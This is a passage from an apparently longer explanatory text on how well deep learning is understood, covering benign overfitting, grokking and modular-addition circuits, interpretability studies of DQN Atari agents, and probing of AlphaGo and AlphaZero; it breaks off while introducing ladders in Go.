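The name "benign overfitting" comes from Bartlett and colleagues, who in 2020 analysed how a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random. Even the best possible rule will disagree with 10 per cent of new labels, so a network with no training errors must have a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training and test error. No theory that relies on proving this gap is small can explain the network's success. Bartlett and colleagues split the fitted function into a smooth part, which makes the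 predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noisy points and has little effect elsewhere. Their detailed results covered linear regression and two-layer networks under conditions where they behave almost like linear models, but not the deep networks that had raised the question.

The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, came closer to real networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain how it works. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, then a linear approximation describes the output f for an input x:

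f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output. When training corrects the output for one photograph x′, the output for another photograph x changes in proportion to the kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel thus measures similarity. If K is large for two photographs of dogs and small for a dog and a ship, correcting the network's output for one dog will help with the other and barely affect its output for the ship. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, the approximation becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. Researchers can then calculate what the network will output after training and accurately predict its test error from the structure of the data.

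But this works only because the hidden layers hardly change. A network in this regime could not develop curve detectors like those in InceptionV1, because its features stay as they were at the random start. Simon and colleagues add that the theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. From 2018, several groups studied a different limit, scaling down the output more strongly as the network widened so that the weights had to move further. Infinitely wide networks do learn features in this limit, but researchers have solved the equations only for particular kinds of data and simplified networks.

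### Grokking

Progress was much faster on a smaller problem. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97. Each answer in these tables is the remainder after division by 97. The numbers were represented by arbitrary symbols, which did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

In one run, researchers trained a network on half of the table for modular division. It had nearly mastered that half within 1,000 steps, but it could solve almost none of the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it approached perfect accuracy there only near a million. Anyone who had stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples. The researchers called this late jump "grokking".

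A year later, in January 2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues) described the algorithm that such a network had learned for addition modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. In addition modulo 7, for example, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. These add up to 411.4 degrees, or one full turn plus 51.4. That is the position of 1, which is the correct answer for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

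The network has no angles to add, so it works with their sines and cosines. Its first layer converts each number a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where p is the modulus and k is the number of steps around the circle between consecutive numbers. The middle of the network combines these values for a and b by the school formula for the cosine of a sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

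For 3 and 5 with k = 1, this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, the cosine of 51.4 degrees. A matching formula gives the sine. The last layer then scores every candidate answer c:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over several values of k

| Candidate answer to 3 + 5 modulo 7 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
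| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

A single frequency k is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the margin can be tiny. Modulo 113, for example, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998 at k = 1, compared with 1 for the right answer. Different wrong answers score highly at each frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies cancels them out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies.

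To test the explanation, the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with formulas built from waves of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. The loss rose substantially when they removed any of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five. These interventions covered most of what the network does, which nobody had achieved for InceptionV1. The researchers could also check the result on every possible input.

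Nanda and colleagues used the same knowledge to follow the algorithm as it formed. At intervals during training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised its training examples for the first 1,400 passes through the data. The circular algorithm then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new sums remained poor. After that, the network shed its memorised answers and its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly. They attribute this to weight decay, which favours solutions with small weights, because the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does.

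This explains the network's mechanism and, less fully, how training produced it. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues had produced their million-step example with no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the cause in every case. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression.

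### The clock and the pizza

In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that some networks add in a different way. They named the angle-adding method the clock and the new one the pizza. In the pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 3 and 5 falls on the same line through the centre of the circle as the midpoint between 2 and 6, and the point for 4 and 4 is on that line too. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 7, so the line identifies the answer. The disadvantage is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where all the lines meet. This shrinks the score by a factor that depends on how far apart the numbers are:

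pizza score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. Under the clock it always scores 1, so the two explanations predict different scores for the same network.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one in which they had fixed the attention at a constant value. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. The scores for right answers depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the modified network, but only a little in the standard one. When the team isolated one of the modified network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Across a range of designs between these two, networks switched sharply from one method to the other,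 and some used neither.

Later work challenged the clock explanation even for the networks that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The shared algorithm in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* would be compatible with both accounts, but some of the same researchers went further in December 2025. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons that share a frequency formed the flat disc that results from adding two positions on a circle, as in the pizza method. The researchers concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

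If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. No one disputes the frequencies or the finding that the network fails without them. The claim that these networks add using a few waves therefore lagged the January 2022 paper by one year. Every explanation of how they combine the waves has been challenged, even though the network has a single layer and only does addition.

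Multiplication took longer to explain than addition. Power and colleagues had noted in 2022 that multiplying modulo a prime is the same as adding, apart from the names of the symbols. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 3 is 3¹ and 5 is equivalent to 3⁵, their product is equivalent to 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, as 15 does. Researchers who looked for the waves of ordinary addition in networks trained to multiply found a dense jumble of frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reordered the numbers by their exponents, and the jumble reduced to a few frequencies. This explanation came more than four years after the grokking paper, which already contained the mathematical idea.

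*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of why training produces waves in two-layer networks, covering the process from the start of training to the finished algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), published eight months later, still described the question as not fully answered and tried to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

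### Old theory or new theory

Researchers disagree about whether generalisation in large networks still needs a new theory. Wilson argues that it never did. Some long-standing theorems limit the test error by how far someone can compress the trained network, however many rules the design could have produced. In a slightly simplified form, the limit is:

test error ≤ training error + √[ (B · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

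B is the number of bits needed to store the network in a code chosen before training, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. A network with 1.65 million weights stored at 32 bits each has a B of about 53 million. With 50,000 training photographs and a δ of 5 per cent, the limit on its test error is about 1,900 per cent, which is useless. If the same network compresses to 5,000 bits, its test error is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them can't be compressed below that size, so the limit stays above 100 per cent. Compressed size therefore distinguishes the two runs of the random-label experiment, which capacity could not do.

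Real networks can be compressed enough to give useful limits on their error. Wilson cites a calculation by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) showing, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on unseen CIFAR-10 images. Wilson also reproduces benign overfitting with a 150th-degree polynomial whose higher powers are penalised more heavily. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can still pass through every point of pure noise.

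Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves unexplained why the networks that fit the data should be compressible. The limit is tight only if they are compressible in the chosen code, and that depends on the data. The classical guarantees needed no such assumption. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on the code, since a rule that is short in one code can be long in another. Wilson answers that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards simple patterns, but that is the assumption Sterkenburg and colleagues want justified.

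Wilson's argument resolves the apparent paradox. A network with more weights than examples can generalise, and old mathematics can guarantee that a particular network does. But calculating this guarantee after training does not explain why training on photographs produces compressible networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly, and lists learning internal features among the things that do set neural networks apart.

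Simon and thirteen colleagues, including Jacot, took the opposite approach in April 2026. They argue that a new theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging and will resemble physics in predicting averages and overall trends rather than the value of every weight. Their evidence includes the infinite-width limits, exactly solvable simplified networks, and simple laws relating error to network size. In one solvable case, a network with its nonlinear steps removed learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often behave similarly. Theory has also helped developers carry training settings over from small networks to large ones.

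Their own paper contains much of the case against them. They describe current understanding as "primitive", say that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and concede that each solvable nonlinear model covers only part of the problem and that no unified framework exists yet. A growing number of partial results is compatible with a future theory, but we would also expect it if those results never combined into one.

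Learning mechanics studies the process of training, but Wilson cites experiments suggesting that this process may matter less than the structure of the network and the data. Chiang and colleagues (2022) guessed weights at random until a set fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. If most weights that fit the data also generalise, the path that training takes is less important. Training dynamics would still be needed to explain which features form and how a practical method finds good weights without guessing. Neither approach has yet explained why training gave AlexNet features that work on new photographs, a question that has been open for more than 14 years.

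## DQN and the Atari games

An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This suits video games, where nobody labels the right moves and a point may come thousands of frames after the move that earned it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent, a deep Q-network or DQN, received only the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. The researchers, at the London company DeepMind, trained a separate network for each game but kept the design and nearly all the settings the same.

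### Learning from the screen and the score

A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, a point ten steps later counts for about 0.90. An agent that knew every Q-value would only have to pick the action with the highest one. DQN estimates these values with a convolutional network much smaller than AlexNet. The network takes in the last four frames, because a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving, and outputs one Q-value for each action.

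The training method relies on a simple identity. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. After each move from situation s to situation s′, this gives a target for the network's estimate:

target = r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Suppose the network assigns "up" a value of 0.50 in a game of Pong. The agent moves up and scores nothing, and the network assigns the best action on the next screen a value of 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, so training adjusts the weights to move the estimate from 0.50 towards 0.79. Over millions of frames, credit for a point spreads backwards to the moves that led to it.

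Training is difficult because the targets come from the network's own estimates, which change as it learns. Successive frames are also nearly identical, and the agent's current behavior determines what data it gets. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that currently mostly moves left gets most of its new data from the left-hand side of the screen. They addressed these problems with experience replay, in which the program stored the last million frames and each update used 32 stored moves drawn at random. In 2015, DeepMind added a target network, a frozen copy of the network that the program used to calculate the targets and refreshed at fixed intervals.

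The table gives average scores from 2013, except for the human figure, which is an expert player's median score after about two hours of practice on each game.

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
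| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results on the last three games to their need for strategies that extend over long periods.

In February 2015, DeepMind published results for 49 games in the journal *Nature*. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains how the team put the games on one scale:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random play) / (human − random play)

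By this formula, the 2013 agent scored about 560 per cent on Breakout and 6 per cent on Seaquest. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, the 2015 version beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached at least 75 per cent of the human score on 29. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Maps of internal activity and a program for Pong

In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Baram and Mannor recorded the activity of the 512 neurons in DQN's last hidden layer for 120,000 situations in each game. They used t-SNE to map the situations, placing those with similar activity close together, and coloured the map by features such as the ball's position.

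The clearest map came from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks. The map separated situations before and after the tunnel was finished, and divided each set further by the ball's position. One group contained situations in which a bug had let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network assigned these the same high values as situations with a finished tunnel, which suggests that its activity reflected what usually happened next as well as how the screen looked.

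The maps also helped diagnose bad play. In Seaquest, a submarine earns points immediately for shooting enemies, but earns points for rescuing divers only after collecting six and surfacing. DQN never collected more than two. Its value estimates rose with the oxygen supply but not with the presence of a diver, whether or not the diver had been collected.

Zahavy and colleagues concluded that DQN had learned an internal model of each game, and that the way it grouped situations explained its success. These conclusions go well beyond the evidence. Their maps describe what information the last layer contains, but they did not change that layer's activity to test whether the agent's play depended on it. They also used the groups to build a simplified model of the agent's play. This model did better than 10,000 models built from random groups, but almost any sensible grouping would. Good play also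 does not show that an agent has a good model of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested five agents designed to learn a model of the game, and found a clear gap between how well they played and how good their models were.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017), in *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, ignored the network's internals and searched for a short program that would choose the same moves. They recorded one game of Pong played by a DQN, extracted the positions of the ball and both paddles from every frame, and let the search combine these by addition, subtraction and scaling. One of the best programs amounted to a proportional controller, a rule that makes a correction in proportion to an error:

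movement = k · (height of ball − height of own paddle)

The best program gave slightly more weight to the paddle's position than to the ball's, which damped the movement a little.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy then had the program play 100 games. It averaged 11.1 points, compared with 18.9 for the DQN and 9.3 for a human. The human figure is DeepMind's from 2015, and the player in the 2013 tests had managed only −3, so the comparison with people means little. The gap between the program and the DQN matters more, and the researchers attributed it to the position detector, which may have missed things that the network used. The program played fairly well, which shows that following the ball is enough for decent Pong but not that the DQN followed the ball. The computer opponent also follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent are closely related during an ordinary game.

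### Saliency maps and the Breakout tunnel

Most attempts to explain Atari agents used saliency maps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made theirs by blurring one small region of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's scores for its actions changed. Their agents were trained with A3C instead of DQN and had a memory of earlier frames.

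In one good test of the method, the researchers trained some agents on screens with extra pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and the maps correctly highlighted those pixels. They also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the extra pixels. Without the maps, 48 per cent of the students judged that agent to be the more robust, and with the maps 26 per cent did.

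Greydanus and colleagues then used the maps to interpret agents whose strategies they did not know. In Pong, as the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. In Breakout, the left side of the wall became salient within 20 frames and remained salient, and they described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

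The tunnel appears again in Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, who did study DQNs. Their heatmaps start with the Q-value of the chosen action and share it out backwards through the network. Each neuron j passes its share R to the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions q:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

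Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks on Breakout, saved each one at 200 points in training, and made heatmaps of the same screens for every saved version. The ball gained relevance first, the paddle soon after, and the tunnel after roughly 40 to 50 training epochs of 100,000 updates each. They took this order as evidence that a strategy was developing. The tunnel never gained much relevance in a network with one fully connected layer instead of two, and that network played below human level.

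But the tunnel did not stand out at all in their gradient maps of the same six networks. They considered their own method clearer, and it may be, but a researcher using only gradients would have reached the opposite conclusion about the tunnel. The randomised-weights test for image classifiers had already shown that a map may look convincing even if it depends little on what the network has learned.

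The team's observations of actual play are more reliable. DQN normally makes an occasional random move. When the team removed these moves, a trained agent missed the ball and pushed its paddle partly out of view at the right edge. The screen then stopped changing, so the agent kept choosing "right" and the game stalled.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how far such inferences could be trusted. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about agents playing Atari and other games, 46 claims in total. All 46 treated a highlighted region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed a reason for its behaviour. Only three were accompanied by a further experiment. In one of these, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Q-learning agent was repeating memorised routes in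 Ms. Pac-Man, so they placed an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent passed it by.

Atrey and colleagues wanted more tests like that one. Blurring or masking pixels produces screens that could never occur in the game, so they used a reimplementation of the games in which they could change the game itself and then draw a normal screen. They trained agents with A2C, a relative of A3C, and tested three explanations suggested by the maps.

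The first was that a Breakout agent learns to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the pattern of bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient in some positions and more salient in others. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency.

The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to decide where to go next. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, by varying amounts, but the salience of the score hardly changed. The agent therefore depended on the score display in some way, as Zahavy and colleagues had suspected of DQN. But its behaviour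 could not be inferred from the saliency maps, since similar maps accompanied quite different play.

The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them, but the pattern people had noticed wasn't there. In 1,000 frames of play, an enemy's salience had almost nothing to do with its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer or farther away made no real difference either.

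The researchers chose these three explanations themselves, from two games, so the failures do not give an error rate for the 46 published claims. The Breakout result also leaves open a narrower explanation. Zahavy and colleagues found that their DQN always dug on the left, and an agent could have learned to aim at a tunnel in one place without being able to recognise tunnels in general. But nobody had established even this narrower claim by 2019, four years after DeepMind made the tunnel famous.

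### Following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that agents can learn to use this clue. They had built agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree, based on quantities such as the distance between two objects, so they could see which distances mattered. They also trained ordinary neural network agents with a method called PPO. Saliency maps for these agents looked sensible, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, an agent failed even to catch the ball.

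In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues extended the test to DQN and other games. They edited the console's memory during play to make games easier, or at least no harder, for a person. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent.

| Game | Change | DQN, original game | DQN, changed game |
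|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stops as the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 | 4 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer turns red | 92 | −2 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stop moving | 5,431 | 198 |

More than 120 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version. Their average scores improved in 13 of 15 games.

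The Pong result contradicts the 2017 explanation of a DQN as a ball-following program. That program does not use the opponent's position, so it should play about as well against a motionless opponent, but the DQN went from winning nearly every point to losing most of them. The two studies used different trained networks, which might have learned different strategies, but the 2017 explanation does not hold for Pong DQNs in general.

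What should replace it is less certain. Blüml and colleagues regard the drop as evidence of a shortcut, but changing a few colours did just as much damage in Breakout and Boxing, where the movement stayed the same. A DQN may fail on many kinds of unfamiliar screen, including one with a motionless opponent. The experiment shows that the network's play depends on the opponent moving normally, but finding out whether it uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height would require looking inside the network. Reliance on the opponent is not inevitable, since an agent trained by a method called IMPALA scored 9 in the original Pong and 6 in the changed version.

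### Why the training did not diverge

A separate question is why DQN's training worked at all. Theorists had shown in the 1990s that Q-learning can diverge when a neural network supplies its estimates, meaning that the estimates grow without limit. For example, suppose a single weight w determines the estimated values of two situations, which are w for the first and 2w for the second. The first situation leads to the second, the game then ends, and there is no reward at any point, so both values should be 0.

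If training uses only the step from the first situation to the second, the target for the first is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. This is larger than w whenever w is positive, so each update raises w, which raises the target again. A target network only slows this growth. If w starts at 1, it climbs to 1.98, the program refreshes the frozen copy, w climbs to 3.92, and so on.

The result changes if training uses the final step equally often. With a step size of α, the two updates together change w by:

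α(1.98w − w) − α · 2 · 2w = −3.02αw

Now w shrinks towards 0, as it should. Experience replay may help for a similar reason, since it mixes moves from a long stretch of actual play. This is an argument by analogy and does not prove anything about a network with many thousands of weights.

Mnih and colleagues knew that training could diverge and had no guarantee that it wouldn't, but they reported no divergence in any of their experiments. Google Research later reported that disabling replay caused a severe drop in performance. This shows that replay matters but doesn't explain why the full method is stable.

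In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind examined the problem in many variants of DQN. DQN limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no true Q-value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. Estimates above 100 were common in some variants, especially those without a separate target network, so DQN's training was less sound than its scores suggested. But the estimates did not grow without limit, and the theory's worst case was still rare in practice.

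Research on loss of plasticity found a slower kind of damage, in which a network that trains for a long time on changing targets can become worse at learning anything new. Sokar and colleagues reported in 2023 that a growing share of neurons in DQN-type agents became almost inactive during training on Atari games, and that resetting these neurons improved performance. They found the same growth in image classifiers when they kept changing the labels, but not when the labels stayed fixed, which points to DQN's moving targets as a cause. This explains one way training deteriorates, but why it usually succeeds first has been only partly explained.

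### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

None of these studies traces how the layers of a DQN get from pixels to a Q-value. Researchers have come closer with a later agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent in 2019. They gave its network a memory that it updates several times before each move, but no search procedure or model of the game. The agent still behaved as if it planned, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

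In 2025, Bush and colleagues tested whether an agent of this design actually planned. They trained simple probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would later step onto the square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. With these probes they could read whole routes before the agent had moved, and the routes improved as the network went on computing. When they added the pattern for a different route to the network's activity, the agent often took that route. No one had tested the maps of DQN's last layer with this kind of intervention. Later that year, Taufeeque and colleagues described some of the weights that store and extend such routes.

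Sokoban suits this work because the board is a grid, the network keeps the same grid in its internal activity, and a plan is easy to compare with the moves that follow. DQN's last hidden layer, by contrast, mixes information from the whole screen, and it is unclear what a plan for Pong would look like. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead in networks that play chess, which also has a board.

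The lags for DQN below run from December 2013, when the first results appeared.

| Kind of explanation | What it covers | First serious test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A Pong DQN follows the ball | 2017, program plays 100 games | 3 to 4 years, contradicted in 2025 |
| Behavioural | A Pong DQN depends on its opponent's normal movement | May 2025, motionless opponent | About 11½ years |
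| Representational | How DQN's last layer groups game situations | 2016, comparison with random groups only | 2 to 3 years, on weak evidence |
| Mechanistic | How a DQN computes its Q-values | None | 13 years as of December 2026, open |
| Training | Why DQN's training is usually stable | 2018, partial | 13 years for a full explanation, open |
| Representational | Plans in the Sokoban agent | 2025, researchers change the plan | About 6 years after that agent |

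## AlphaGo and the game-playing networks that followed

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Programs had been beating chess champions since the 1990s by calculating many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with rules that people had written. Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and nobody had managed to write good scoring rules for it. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that used neural networks instead of written rules.

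According to a timeline from the University of Alberta, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in March 2016.

### The search and the networks

AlphaGo's policy network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network takes in a position and estimates who will win.

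A tree search connects the two. It explores possible continuations many thousands of times. Each time, it starts from the current position and follows, at every turn, the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far of continuations that began with move a, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the program combines the value network's estimate with the outcome of a fast simulated game and uses the result to update Q for every move that led there. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

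Suppose c is 5 and the search has made 40,000 tries. An ordinary move with a probability of 0.4, an average result of 0.05 and 20,000 tries gets a bonus of 0.02, for a score of 0.07. A move with a probability of 0.0001 that the search has never tried has an average of 0 and a bonus of 0.10, so the search tries it next. After nine tries its bonus is down to 0.01, and from then on it gets more tries only if its average result is above 0.06, so the search can still end up choosing an unlikely move if its results stay good enough.

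The designers wrote this procedure and could look up every number in it, but they could not say which properties of a position made the networks output a particular probability or estimate.

### Move 37

On its 37th move in the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. Professionals would not normally play it in that part of the board. According to a Manning textbook on programming Go, Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying. The commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, told a Go magazine the next day, "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it."

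AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reasons that the move's average result in the search must have been very high to offset that low probability. This explains how the search selected the move, but the average came partly from the value network, and nobody knew what that network had detected in those positions.

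Go players have since explained why the move was good, but a person can do that convincingly without knowing how AlphaGo arrived at it. A contributor to the forum discussion *What was so great about move 37* dismissed such explanations as after-the-fact stories.

Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move led AlphaGo to play badly. According to an account of the match published by O'Reilly, Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, announced in June 2016 that they had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after that move. A successful repair is evidence that the team had found where the program went wrong, but not that they knew how its networks evaluated positions.

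### Learning from self-play alone

Because AlphaGo had trained on human games, its networks could have picked up human ideas by imitation. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, used no human games at all. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, has a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the expected result v. The weights start out random, the program plays against itself using search, and training reduces this quantity:

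loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training the network to match it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. This makes it reasonable to expect steady progress, but it doesn't explain what the network learns or guarantee anything about positions that rarely come up in the program's own games.

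DeepMind published its methods but not the trained networks, so outsiders built their own. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts how Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open Go program, and how Leela Chess Zero followed. Most later research used such recreations. Even *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) studied ELF OpenGo, an open version of AlphaGo Zero. The paper trained other networks to imitate ELF OpenGo's value network and used them to map how neighbouring stones influenced the score, so the accuracy of the maps depends on how closely those networks matched the value network.

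### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's own researchers could examine the original AlphaZero network. In November 2021, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* whether a network trained without human games would still represent human ideas about chess.

They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these and took others, such as king safety and mobility, from the scoring rules of the conventional chess program Stockfish 8. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a linear probe for each concept at each of 20 layers and at many points during the network's million training steps. They kept the probes simple by adding a penalty for using many activations.

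Many concepts became much easier to predict at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. From 64,000 steps, a probe after the tenth layer explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Probes that read the raw board or an untrained network generally did much worse, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes of deeper layers were better at predicting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggested that the network computes at least one move ahead without any search.

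The probes' worst errors came in 12 positions where a probe gave White a far better score than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't have to account for a pending capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's network does have to account for it.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that probes measure only correlation, and they did not alter the network's activity to test whether it used these concepts. In the journal version, published in November 2022, they still called the results "far from a complete understanding".

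### Ladders in Go

In Go, the empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling all of them. In a ladder, each of the attacker's moves leaves the group with one liberty, and the group zigzags across the board as the defender extends it to escape. The ladder usually ends in capture at the edge, unless another of the defender's stones lies in its path. To predict the outcome, a network has to relate stones at opposite ends of the board.

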